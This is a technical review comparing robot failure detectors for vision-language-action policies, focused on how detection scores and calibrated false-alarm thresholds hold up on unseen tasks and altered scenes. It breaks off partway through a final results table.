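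Moving every failure time two seconds later, which turns some late alarms into early ones, raised VLA-TuG's score on unseen LIBERO-X tasks by 2.1 to 2.4 points and SAFE-LSTM's by 3.5 to 4.0. The detectors' ranking did not change, so errors of that size in Gemini's labels would probably not matter much.

On a real Kinova arm with eight tasks, with one held out at a time, VLA-TuG's score fell from 47.6 on seen tasks to 25.8 on unseen ones, and SAFE-LSTM's fell from 44.5 to 25.1. Both unseen scores are close to the 20 that random alarms score, and their standard deviations are 11.6 and 18.8, respectively. As on the Franka, detectors that worked well on familiar tasks were of little use on an unfamiliar task, even in the same room.

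### Labels for single steps

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) also object to labeling whole rollouts as failures, but they address the problem differently. They first train their detector on rough labels computed from the policy's planned actions. A step gets a higher failure label if successive plans are inconsistent or if the planned movements are large. A person then reviews the rollouts for which the detector makes its least certain predictions, up to 15% of the total, and marks where the failure begins in each and, if the robot recovers, where it ends.

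Ma and colleagues train on three LIBERO-10 tasks and test on the other seven. When ranking whole rollouts of unseen tasks, their best version reaches an ROC-AUC of 0.818 for the policy π0 and 0.826 for π0-FAST. SAFE-MLP reaches 0.677 and 0.695 in the same test. For OpenVLA, their two versions reach only 0.503 and 0.561.

The rough labels show why a rule about actions may not carry over. On unseen tasks, detectors trained on these labels alone scored between 0.30 and 0.47 with π0 and OpenVLA (worse than chance), but about 0.74 with π0-FAST. Ma and colleagues observed that π0-FAST tends to fail by swinging wildly, which the rule flags. OpenVLA tends to stall and π0 tends to repeat the same failed grasp, but the rule scores both as calm, normal behavior. The human labels corrected this for π0 but hardly for OpenVLA.

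### Watching only the actions

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network of about 24,000 parameters that does not observe the scene, so a new scene cannot confuse it. The network has two main inputs, both computed from the policy's planned actions. VLAs such as π0 replan before they have carried out the whole previous plan, so successive plans overlap. The first input is the mean squared difference between the plans over the overlapping steps, which rises when the policy keeps revising its plan. The second is the overall size of the planned actions, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The network also receives the elapsed time as a fraction of the time limit and an embedding of the instruction.

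Huang and colleagues measure ROC-AUC from the scores in the first quarter of each rollout. SAFE-MLP and ActProbe perform about equally well on seen tasks, but ActProbe's ROC-AUC falls much less on unseen ones. Averaged over the four combinations of policy and simulator that have unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP drops from 0.765 on seen tasks to 0.648 on unseen ones, and ActProbe drops from 0.760 to 0.738.

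ActProbe's reliance on the instruction embedding is a weakness. In tests with GR00T on RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, it scored 0.830 on opening doors and drawers with the correct instruction, 0.706 with no instruction, and 0.491 with an instruction from another category of task. On coffee-making tasks it scored 0.823, 0.628 and 0.400, respectively. An instruction unlike any in training might mislead the detector in the same way, although Huang and colleagues found that a different instruction from the same category usually did little harm.

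Detectors that watch only the actions can also miss failures where the robot confidently picks up the wrong object, because it still moves smoothly and sticks to its plan. In the LIBERO-X data of Podolinsky and colleagues, 37% of failures were of this kind. When they ran ActProbe on this data, it scored 12 to 20 on their early-detection measure even on seen tasks, no better than random alarms. The wrong-object failures are a plausible reason, though Podolinsky and colleagues did not test this.

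### Unseen by the detector or by the policy

All these papers call a task "unseen" if the detector was trained on no rollouts from it, though the policy may have been trained on it extensively. For LIBERO, *SAFE* uses versions of the policies that their developers had fine-tuned on LIBERO. Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on demonstrations of all eight Kinova tasks, including whichever one they withheld from the detector. Because the policy has learned to handle these tasks, its embeddings may be easier to interpret than they would be on tasks new to both the policy and the detector.

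The Franka test in *SAFE* is closer to how people would use a generalist robot. Its policy was trained on DROID, a large public collection of Franka recordings, and received no demonstrations of the 13 tasks, although DROID may contain similar ones. Huang and colleagues go further in two tests where a humanoid robot must put objects in a dish. Neither the objects nor the dish appeared in the simulated rollouts used to develop the policy and the detector. But each test has only 12 trials, and they report alarms at one fixed threshold instead of an ROC-AUC.

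Studies also differ in how closely their unseen tasks resemble the seen ones. LIBERO-10 consists of long tabletop tasks in one simulator. For RoboCasa, Huang and colleagues hold out seven tasks and train on the rest, so a held-out drawer task may closely resemble tasks in training. The new-skill split of Podolinsky and colleagues leaves a whole type of behavior out of training. On unseen simulated tasks, VLA-TuG and six of the eight detectors they compared it with had their lowest scores on this split.

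*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a recurrent detector by comparing scores instead of labeling steps, and tests it on real robots. The highest score in a failed rollout must exceed the highest score in a successful one by a margin, and within a failed rollout the average score must be higher after the sharpest rise than before it. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, so its results also depend on the alarm threshold.

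On an xArm 6 robot, the balanced accuracy of Park and colleagues' detector fell from 0.966 on seen tasks to 0.914 on unseen ones in a suite of cube tasks, and rose from 0.968 to 0.972 in a suite of kitchen tasks. SAFE-MLP reached 0.797 and 0.878 on the same unseen tasks. Balanced accuracy is normally no higher than ROC-AUC, because the ROC curve usually runs above the straight lines from any of its points to its two endpoints. SAFE-MLP must therefore have ranked failures against successes much better on the unseen xArm tasks than on the unseen Franka tasks, where its ROC-AUC was 0.642. The Franka tasks ranged from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, while each xArm suite had a common theme. Even in simulation, Park and colleagues' detector had a larger drop on a different benchmark, VLABench, from 0.856 to 0.713.

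### The same detector in four papers

Four of the papers tested SAFE-MLP on LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA and π0, which gives a direct check on whether their numbers are comparable.

| Reported by | Measure | OpenVLA, seen → unseen | π0, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | ROC-AUC, rollouts cut to equal length | 0.727 → 0.735 | 0.735 → 0.733 |
| Ma and colleagues | ROC-AUC, three training tasks | 0.604 → 0.545 | 0.784 → 0.677 |
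| Huang and colleagues | ROC-AUC, first quarter of the rollout | 0.809 → 0.679 | 0.773 → 0.589 |
| Park and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 0.823 → 0.775 | 0.870 → 0.801 |

On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP's scores range from close to chance to 0.775. Depending on who ran the test, its score is either no lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones or up to 0.18 lower. The gap between its best and worst results is larger than most of the reported improvements of new detectors over it.

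Training data and tuning explain some of the differences. Ma and colleagues trained on 90 rollouts from three tasks, whereas *SAFE* used 210 from seven, and a detector trained on only three tasks has less chance to learn what failures have in common. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE-MLP with its default settings, while *SAFE* tuned them for each setup.

In the tests by Huang and colleagues, SAFE-MLP ranks seen OpenVLA rollouts better from their first quarter than it does in *SAFE* from a much longer stretch, even though early steps should contain less evidence. Differences in rollout length may explain this if the quarter is measured against each rollout's own length, as their definition suggests. A success that takes half the time limit would then supply only half as many steps as a failure that runs to the end. Because SAFE-MLP's score is a running total that grows with every step, the failure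 would tend to score higher.

The effect could be stronger over whole rollouts. Huang and colleagues report that ActProbe reaches a whole-rollout ROC-AUC of 0.991 on unseen OpenVLA tasks, while Ma and colleagues measured 0.585 with the same detector, policy and benchmark. ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input, and in LIBERO only failures last until the time limit. If the rollouts were not cut to equal length, a detector that used only elapsed time would do as well.

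Competing research groups' results are also hard to compare. In each paper, the group's own detector does best on most unseen tasks, but the group usually ran the competing detectors itself. FailureSpot had no public code, so Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. Their version scored 19.6 on new skills, which may reflect the method, the harder tasks or the reconstruction.

Absolute scores from different papers therefore cannot be ranked together. Comparisons within a paper are safer because all detectors are tested on the same rollouts. Mahalanobis distance performs fairly well on seen tasks but poorly on unseen ones in *SAFE*, in the LIBERO-X tests of Podolinsky and colleagues, and in those of Park and colleagues. In the last of these, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.670 on seen tasks to 0.513 on unseen ones. Scores on seen tasks are a poor guide to which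 detector will work best on a new task.

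## How far do false-alarm rates drift on unseen tasks?

In the most detailed published measurement, thresholds that kept the false-alarm rate close to its target on seen tasks produced roughly 1.5 to 2 times the target rate on unseen ones. Few other papers report this rate. Most instead report ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, or balanced accuracy, which combines false alarms and missed failures into one score.

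### One split on five benchmarks

An appendix to *SAFE* plots the share of successful rollouts that raise no alarm at different values of α. The bands were calibrated on seen tasks and tested on unseen ones. If the scores are exchangeable, each curve should lie close to the line 1 − α. The curves for the two SAFE detectors stayed close to it for OpenVLA on LIBERO and π0 on SimplerEnv. They fell below it, indicating too many false alarms, for π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO and for π0-FAST on the Franka arm. No competing detector stayed close to the line on all five benchmarks either.

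All these curves come from a single random split of the tasks. For OpenVLA, such a split leaves roughly 75 successes for calibration and 80 for testing. With numbers that small, the measured false-alarm rate at a 20% target has a standard deviation of at least six percentage points, even if the scores are exchangeable. A close match or a modest excess on one split may therefore be due to chance.

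The calibration rollouts were also used to choose the detector's settings. This favours settings that happen to give those successes low scores, which lowers the threshold and raises the false-alarm rate on any new rollout, even from a seen task. No untouched rollouts of seen tasks remained to measure the size of this effect. It probably doesn't explain the pattern, though, because the search covered well over 100 combinations of settings per detector for SimplerEnv, where the false-alarm rate stayed near its target, and only 12 for the Franka, where the rate was too high.

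### Fourteen calibrations on LIBERO-X

In a cleaner test, Podolinsky and colleagues used three sets of rollouts from seen tasks. They chose the network on the first, calibrated on the second and measured false alarms on the third, then again on unseen tasks. They ran this test 14 times with their detector, VLA-TuG: three times each on the new-task and new-combination splits, and once for each of the eight skills in the new-skill split. The table gives the average false-alarm rates for the two conformal rules.

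| Target | Max-conformal, seen | Max-conformal, unseen | Functional band, seen | Functional band, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 9.8% | 14.9% |
| 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 21.9% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 18.0% | 30.7% |
| 25% | 25.1% | 48.7% | 22.7% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 27.8% | 54.1% |
| 40% | 37.6% | 69.8% | 38.7% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 46.1% | 79.2% | 49.0% | 83.1% |

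On seen tasks, both rules behave as the theory predicts. On unseen tasks, the max-conformal rule produces an average false-alarm rate of 37% when the target is 20%. With a target of 25%, the rate already exceeds 40%, the level above which Podolinsky and colleagues call a detector impractical.

False-alarm rates drift upward at every target, probably because training lowered the scores of successful rollouts on the seen tasks. The calibration rollouts are new to the detector, but they come from those same tasks, where it has learned what normal progress looks like. It has not been trained on the unseen tasks.

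Typical successes scored much higher on unseen tasks, while the highest scores rose less, perhaps because VLA-TuG's score cannot exceed 1. The 50% threshold lies near the median maximum score of successes on seen tasks, and about four in five successes on unseen tasks scored above it. If scores were normally distributed and all rose equally, a shift of that size would also have raised the false-alarm rate at the 10% target to about 32%, but the measured rate was 15.6%. The false-alarm rate therefore exceeds a strict target by fewer percentage points than a loose one.

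Individual runs also varied widely around the averages. At the 10% target, the standard deviation of the max-conformal false-alarm rate on unseen tasks was 12.3 points. Seven of the 14 runs met the target, so the other seven must have averaged at least 21%. Someone who calibrates once, for one set of new tasks, may see no drift or a doubling of the false-alarm rate.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms on unseen tasks, but detection would still be worse than on seen tasks. On seen tasks, the max-conformal threshold with a 15% target caught 64.8% of failures early at a false-alarm rate of 14.2%. At a similar false-alarm rate of 15.6%, the detector caught only 35.3% of failures early on unseen tasks. About half of the early detections are lost even at similar false-alarm rates, because the scores separate failures from successes less well on unseen tasks.

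The functional band appears to drift a little less than the constant threshold at targets up to 30%, but it also catches fewer failures. With a 20% target, the band gave 30.7% false alarms and 47.0% early detection on unseen tasks. The max-conformal threshold with a 15% target did better, with 25.8% false alarms and 50.7% early detection. A lower false-alarm rate at the same stated target may just mean that a rule raises fewer alarms overall.

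### Testing thresholds instead of ranking scores

Podolinsky and colleagues recommend Learn-then-Test over the conformal rules and report that its targets are met on unseen tasks far more often. The method comes from *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. Each candidate threshold is presumed bad until the calibration data give strong evidence otherwise.

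The method can control any error rate that is an average over rollouts, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls a risk. Podolinsky and colleagues control two risks, the false-alarm rate and the share of failures that the detector misses or catches too late. The user sets a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum early detection rate β. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every accepted threshold meets both targets. Podolinsky and colleagues set δ to 0.1.

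For a given threshold, let A be the number of false alarms among the nₛ successful calibration rollouts, and let B be the number of the n_f failed ones without an early alarm. The test computes

p₁ = P(Bin(nₛ, α) ≤ A) and p₂ = P(Bin(n_f, 1 − β) ≤ B),

where Bin(n, q) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. If the true false-alarm rate were α or worse, a count as low as A would occur with probability at most p₁. The threshold passes only if the larger of p₁ and p₂ is below a preset level.

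That level has to be strict because Podolinsky and colleagues try 181 thresholds, and some bad ones would pass a lenient test by luck. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests, which gives a level of about 0.00055. The documentation of MAPIE, a software library, describes it as always valid but generally conservative.

Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative because it can test each threshold at the full significance level, however many thresholds there are. It orders the thresholds in advance, tests them one at a time, and stops at the first that does not pass. The procedure cannot accept any bad threshold without first accepting the earliest bad one in the order, so the chance of accepting any bad threshold is no greater than the chance of wrongly accepting that one.

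With two targets, the lowest thresholds fail because they cause too many false alarms, and the highest fail because they miss too many failures. A sequence that started at the lowest threshold would stop immediately, so Podolinsky and colleagues start 40 sequences at different places along the list and give each a level of 0.1/40 = 0.0025. Among the accepted thresholds, they use the one with the highest early detection rate on the calibration set. If no threshold passes, the method abstains, and the user learns that this detector and calibration set cannot support the two targets.

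Learn-then-Test applies a much stricter limit than the target false-alarm rate, α. With 80 calibration successes and α = 20%, 15 scores lie above the max-conformal threshold, but Learn-then-Test accepts a threshold only if at most 6 successes (7.5%) trigger an alarm. At α = 10%, it allows only one false alarm.

The results for the same 14 runs follow. All columns after the third cover only the runs in which Learn-then-Test returned a threshold.

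| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs with a threshold | False alarms, seen | False alarms, unseen | False-alarm target met, unseen | Early-detection target met, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 9.8% | 86% of runs | 71% of runs |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 12.4% | 22.7% | 75% | 75% |
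| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 24.5% | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 24.1% | 43.3% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 59.2% | 40% | 90% |

For false-alarm targets from 15% to 50%, Learn-then-Test met the target on unseen tasks in 40–86% of the runs where it gave a threshold. The max-conformal rule met the same targets in 0–21% of all runs.

For each false-alarm target, Podolinsky and colleagues searched early-detection targets from 10% to 95% in steps of five points. The second column lists the highest one that at least half of the runs could support. This selection rule guarantees that at least seven runs have a threshold at each reported target. For a user who needs 60% early detection at a 20% false-alarm target, the method would abstain more often than it does in the table.

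### Margin or robustness?

With a 20% false-alarm target, Learn-then-Test had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% on seen tasks and 15.5% on unseen ones. The rate rose by half but stayed under the target because it started so far below it. A max-conformal threshold with a 10% target gave nearly identical rates. The two methods can be matched this way across the whole range of targets, as these pairs show.

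| Rule and stated target | False alarms, seen | False alarms, unseen | Early detection, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Max-conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Learn-then-Test, 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| Max-conformal, 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 50.7% |
| Learn-then-Test, 50% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 77.6% |
| Max-conformal, 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 77.3% |

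The figures cover different sets of runs, since Learn-then-Test abstained in some and the max-conformal rule never did. The runs where Learn-then-Test gave a threshold may well be those with better detectors, which would make the method look better than it is.

The two rules match closely because both choose one constant threshold for the same scores. In any given run, they can therefore only pick different points on the same curve of early detection against false alarms. Learn-then-Test can set a higher threshold or none at all, but it cannot make the scores from an unseen task more like those from a seen task. Its advantage on unseen tasks comes from its margin and from leaving out the runs where it sets no threshold.

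A fair comparison would measure how often a max-conformal threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate stays below 20% on unseen tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues do not report this. In their published comparison, they score both rules against the same stated target, so the rule designed for a lower false-alarm rate is bound to look more reliable.

A margin is still useful, since most users who asked for 20% false alarms would rather get 15% than 37%. But its size depends on the number of calibration rollouts, δ and the number of starting points, not on how different the new tasks are. With 800 calibration successes instead of 80, the same test would allow false alarms in about 16% of them instead of 7.5%, because the larger sample leaves less doubt about the true rate. An engineer who collected ten times as much data from the same seen tasks could therefore end up with a lower threshold and more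 false alarms on unseen tasks. If the margin is meant to protect against new tasks, it would be more transparent to choose a stricter target and state how much drift it should allow for.

On seen tasks, Learn-then-Test, unlike a stricter max-conformal target, provides a guarantee on early detection and a warning when the detector is too weak for one. The warning applies only to seen tasks, so a detector can pass the test comfortably and still lose its ability to recognise failures on a new skill.

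### What "up to 86%" and "at most 21%" count

Podolinsky and colleagues report in their abstract that the bounds on missed detections and false alarms remain valid on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for baselines, but both figures differ slightly from the full results.

The 86% measures only how often the false-alarm target was met. It occurs at the 15% and 30% targets, where the early-detection target was met in only 71% and 57% of runs. The two targets can't both be met more often than the less reliable one, so they were met together in at most 75% of runs at any setting. The 86% also covers only seven runs, of which six met the target. It excludes the seven in which the method abstained, while the baselines' figures exclude none. Across all 14 runs, Learn-then-Test returned a threshold that met the 15% false-alarm target on unseen tasks 43% of the time.

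The 21% figure is correct for the max-conformal rule at targets of 15% and above. The functional band reached 29% at the 15% target. At the 10% target, the max-conformal rule met its target on unseen tasks in 50% of runs and the band in 36%. Learn-then-Test never gave a threshold at 10%, so leaving that target out of a comparison with it is defensible, but this removes the setting where the ordinary rules did best.

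The 14 runs are also not all independent, because they cover only ten sets of unseen tasks. The three runs on the new-task split share one set, the three on the new-combination split share another, and each of the eight skills supplies its own. Even if the seven runs behind the 86% were fully independent, six out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to almost 100%. Podolinsky and colleagues describe these shares as trends rather than precise rates.

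The average false-alarm rates are based on the same ten sets, but one or two runs don't account for the upward drift. With the max-conformal threshold, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks exceeded the 30%, 40% and 50% targets in all 14 runs.

### Limits that follow from balanced accuracy

By contrast, Park and colleagues find that on LIBERO-10, the average failure score of successful rollouts stays low over time on training rollouts, new rollouts of seen tasks, and unseen tasks. This seems to suggest that the false-alarm rate does not drift. But alarms depend on the highest scores, which could rise on unseen tasks even if the average stays low.

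Their robot results allow a more direct check. Balanced accuracy is (D + 1 − F)/2, where D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Since D cannot exceed 1,

F ≤ 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy).

On the xArm robot's unseen kitchen tasks, Park and colleagues' detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.972, so its false-alarm rate was at most 5.6%. On the unseen cube tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.914, so its false-alarm rate was at most 17.2%. These results are averaged over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, so the rate in both suites was below the average target of 20%.

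The same calculation for seen tasks gives a false-alarm rate of at most 6.4% in the kitchen suite and 6.8% in the cube suite. A detector with exactly 20% false alarms could not have a balanced accuracy above 0.90, and this one had about 0.97. Because the rate was far below the target before any task changed, the results on unseen tasks again show a wide margin, not necessarily a threshold that transfers well. In the cube suite, the rate could have more than doubled without exceeding the target. Small test sets or an unnecessarily wide band could produce this gap between the rate and the target.

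For most other results, the limit is too loose to be useful. On unseen VLABench tasks, a balanced accuracy of 0.713 shows only that the false-alarm rate was at most 57%. Ma and colleagues also calibrate a band on seen tasks and test it on unseen ones, but they compute balanced accuracy over individual time steps, so it does not give a limit on the false-alarm rate for whole rollouts.

The only evidence from real robots is therefore the one Franka split in *SAFE*, where the false-alarm rate was too high, and these indirect limits for the xArm, where it was not too high. Podolinsky and colleagues had too few successful Kinova rollouts to repeat their analysis on the real arm.

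### Whether an alarm is right

Someone who has to walk over to the robot cares less about the false-alarm rate than about the chance that an alarm is genuine. Since Learn-then-Test controls both error rates, Podolinsky and colleagues can turn its two targets into a lower limit on that chance. With π again the share of rollouts that fail, replacing the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule with the worst values that the targets allow gives

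P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

Early detections are a subset of all detections, so using the early-detection target β makes the limit somewhat cautious.

With α = 20%, β = 35% and the calibration sets' failure share of about 58%, at least 71% of alarms should be right. If both rates carry over perfectly to a new task but the policy fails only 20% of the time, this minimum drops to 30%. At a failure share of 10%, it is 16%. Calibrating the threshold cannot prevent this drop, because the failure share depends on the policy and the task. A user who relied on the 71% figure would be badly misled, even though the detector met both targets.

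The high failure share in LIBERO-X also makes the published limits look more impressive than they are. At the 15% false-alarm target, the reported limit is 58.1%. The early-detection target is also 15%, and when α and β are equal they cancel, so the limit is just π, the failure share. A detector that raised an alarm at the start of a randomly chosen 15% of rollouts would meet the same two targets, and 58% of its alarms would be correct. In practice, 86% of VLA-TuG's alarms on unseen tasks were correct, which is much better than the guarantee ensures.

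For false-alarm targets from 15% to 30%, the limit held on unseen tasks in every run that had a threshold. It held in 80% of runs at a 40% target and in 70% at 50%. Using the unseen tasks' own failure share reduced the misses at 40% from two in ten runs to none, but at 50% they rose from three to four. The false-alarm rate at the 50% target averaged 59% on unseen tasks, so knowing the correct failure share was not enough to meet that target.

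Podolinsky and colleagues suggest keeping the limit current by estimating the failure share, π, with a moving average during use. This requires someone to record whether each attempt succeeded, and the average will lag whenever the user switches to a much easier or harder task. It also corrects only π. The user still needs labelled successes from the new task to detect a change in the false-alarm rate, even if it has doubled.

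## What happens when the task is familiar but the scene or wording changes?

A robot that can put a bowl on a plate may have to do it in dimmer light, with a toy on the table, or after a user phrases the request differently. These changes can make the policy's inputs unfamiliar even though the task is the same. In Zhu and colleagues' VLA-Scope experiments, OpenVLA succeeded in about half of 1,400 rollouts with such changes. Their classifier flagged the starting input as unfamiliar in 1,184 of those rollouts, and 580 of the flagged rollouts succeeded. If a failure detector had raised an alarm on every flagged input, 49% of its alarms would have been false.

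### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

Failure rates varied widely across the seven kinds of change. OpenVLA failed in 27.5% of rollouts with a changed object layout and 77.5% of those with a changed camera view. The classifier flagged 61% of the changed layouts and every changed camera view as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity and failure are related. But 45 of the 216 inputs it did not flag still led to failure.

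*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) tests an uncertainty score for SmolVLA, a small VLA, on LIBERO-10. The score compares the policy's embedding of a scene with its embeddings of the training demonstrations. It is near 0 if a similar demonstration exists and near 1 if none does. The score distinguished instructions containing a single typo from the originals with a ROC-AUC of 0.97. The ROC-AUC was 0.89 when the camera had moved by 4 cm and 6 degrees, and 0.82 when the target object was 10 cm out of place.

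Across all the changes Keller and colleagues tried, the ones that were easier to detect also tended to reduce the policy's success rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79. The exceptions matter for anyone setting an alarm, because they show that how unfamiliar a change is doesn't always match how much harm it does. Among the changes that the score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made the policy fail every time. Scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

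A familiar instruction can also be wrong for a familiar scene. When the robot received another task's instruction, which named objects that were not on the table, scores based on the images alone or the wording alone stayed at chance (0.50). Scores from later layers, where the policy has combined images and wording, reached 0.93 to 1.00.

### Predicting failure after a change

VLA-Scope's second model predicts failure from three inputs: the kind of change the classifier recognised, 14 statistics about the robot's actions so far, and a running average of the policy's embeddings. Zhu and colleagues tested it on each of the ten tasks after training it on the other nine. In rollouts of up to 220 actions, its ROC-AUC was 0.685 after 10 actions and 0.850 after 60. Without the embeddings, it reached 0.791 after 60 actions, and with only the kind of change as input, it reached 0.674. On the same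 rollouts, SAFE-MLP reached 0.806 and ActProbe 0.813.

Rollout length can't explain these results, because all 1,400 rollouts were still running after 60 actions. However, the held-out tasks were similar to the training tasks. They all come from LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot always picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place differs. All seven kinds of change also appear in the training data, so the 0.850 is evidence only about known disturbances on closely related tasks.

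VLA-Scope also has no calibrated threshold and uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Its false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether earlier alarms count. At the 60th action, 12.5% of the successful rollouts scored above the cut-off, but 50.7% had done so at least once by then. A robot that stops at the first alarm would have interrupted that 50.7%.

### A clean threshold in a changed scene

Perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), the method in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, needs no detector training. It makes four copies of the policy and adds small random changes to some of the weights in each. At every planning step, the original and the copies receive the same images, instruction and random noise. The failure score is the variance between their planned actions, averaged over the last five planning steps. The idea is that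 training data constrain the policy's behaviour in familiar situations, so slightly different copies still plan similar actions there.

The tests used π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. For each of LIBERO's four task suites, a max-conformal threshold with a 5% target was calibrated on 50 successful rollouts in the unaltered scenes. The same threshold was then applied to 500 rollouts for each kind of change. The table averages the results across the four suites.

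| Change | Policy's success rate | PFD's ROC-AUC (range over suites) | PFD's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved | 27% | 0.84 (0.64–0.96) | 0.74 |
| Surroundings changed | 60% | 0.84 (0.80–0.87) | 0.73 |
| Objects' color, texture or size changed | 86% | 0.92 (0.88–0.96) | 0.81 |

PFD had the best average ROC-AUC of the five methods tested (0.866), ahead of a detector based on the entropy of sampled actions (0.843). The novelty detector RND averaged 0.736 and ranged from 0.542 to 0.968.

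The results don't include false-alarm rates, but the rate for one suite must have been far too high. By the definition of balanced accuracy, F = D + 1 − 2 × balanced accuracy, where F is the false-alarm rate and D is the share of failures detected. The rules for reporting detection times imply that PFD caught at least 40% of failures in every suite. When objects moved in LIBERO-Object, balanced accuracy was 0.613, so the false-alarm rate was at least 17%, more than three times the target. At the other extreme, the rate in LIBERO-Spatial with altered objects was at most 19%, which is compatible with the target but doesn't show that the threshold met it.

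A small test on a real arm gave a different ranking. The policy learned to put a green cup in a box, and 20 successful runs with that cup set the detection threshold. The test then used a black cup. RND ranked first, with a ROC-AUC of 0.948 against 0.862 for PFD. Novelty may have been a better sign of failure here, with one task and one changed object, than it is across dozens of scenes.

PFD still needs some failures for choosing how strongly to alter the weights. The best strength was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. On the arm, even a strength of 0.3 lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

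### Which changes do the most damage?

Moving objects hurt π0.5 more than any other change on LIBERO-PRO, while layout changes hurt OpenVLA the least in VLA-Scope. The two tests use different policies and alter scenes in different ways and by different amounts. In one LIBERO-PRO rollout, π0.5 picked up the bowl correctly and then set it down where the plate used to be. A policy that has memorised positions will do worse after any change that moves the target, but it may still succeed when a layout change leaves the target roughly in place.

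Changing the wording of instructions hurt SmolVLA's performance more than most visual changes did. It succeeded in 79% of ordinary rollouts, 27% after Keller and colleagues replaced object names with synonyms, and 13% after they reworded the whole instruction. Blacking out the wrist camera reduced success to zero, but mild image noise and a 20% reduction in light did no visible harm.

Camera changes, moved objects and rewording can each make a competent policy fail most of the time, while mild changes in lighting or image quality seem to matter least. Ranking these factors more finely would require tests that change each one by a comparable amount.

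### Two alarms and one target

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores that need no failed rollouts. One is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those of its fine-tuning data. The other measures how far each new plan departs from the overlapping part of the previous one, relative to the speed of the motion. The detector raises an alarm when either score reaches its threshold.

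Each threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the combined detector may have a rate of up to 10% even when the rollouts are exchangeable. A user who wants 5% overall could set each threshold for a 2.5% rate.

The table shows results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, another version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions. It groups them by task suite instead of by kind of change. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies.

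| Suite | Plan changes: false alarms / detection | Feature distance: false alarms / detection | Either: false alarms / detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 3.7% / 58% | 5.7% / 31% | 11.1% / 78% |
| Spatial | 6.1% / 93% | 5.1% / 44% | 8.9% / 94% |
| Goal | 4.5% / 85% | 3.9% / 20% | 6.5% / 89% |
| LIBERO-10 | 9.6% / 82% | 5.5% / 27% | 14.3% / 89% |

Most of the single-score rates are close to 5%, which would be remarkable if the thresholds came from unaltered scenes but is expected if the calibration successes came from the altered scenes themselves. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated this way in the same paper's real-robot tests, drawing 20 successes at random from the evaluation rollouts. The LIBERO-Plus figures are therefore weak evidence that a threshold set on unaltered scenes carries over to altered ones.

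They are better evidence about the scores. At similar false-alarm rates, changes of plan revealed far more of π0.5's failures than feature distance did, which again suggests that novelty is a poor substitute for signs of failure. The figures for a second policy, X-VLA, are too inconsistent to check this. On LIBERO-10, feature distance alone reportedly caught every failure and the combined detector only 74%, which is impossible if both used the same thresholds.

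### Adding disturbed rollouts on purpose

If ordinary rollouts do not represent the conditions of use, an engineer can change the scene or the instruction and collect more rollouts. *SAFECAST* does this with the SAFE detector. In simulation, it adds an unrelated object that does not obstruct the task, or has ChatGPT reword the instruction without changing its meaning. On a real Franka arm, the changes include soft toys, clutter and different backgrounds. The policy then repeats the task under the new conditions, because it may move differently than it did in the old recordings.

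The new rollouts can go into the detector's training data, its calibration set, both, or neither. Training on them changes the scores, while calibrating on them changes only the threshold, so comparing the four versions helps separate these effects. The simulated tests use 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts per policy. The real-world tests mix new objects, clutter, lighting and starting poses with some new tasks.

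The main measure is F1 = 2PD/(P + D), where D is the detection rate and P is the precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The table gives F1 averaged over targets α from 10% to 90%.

| Disturbed rollouts added to | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (SAFE) | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
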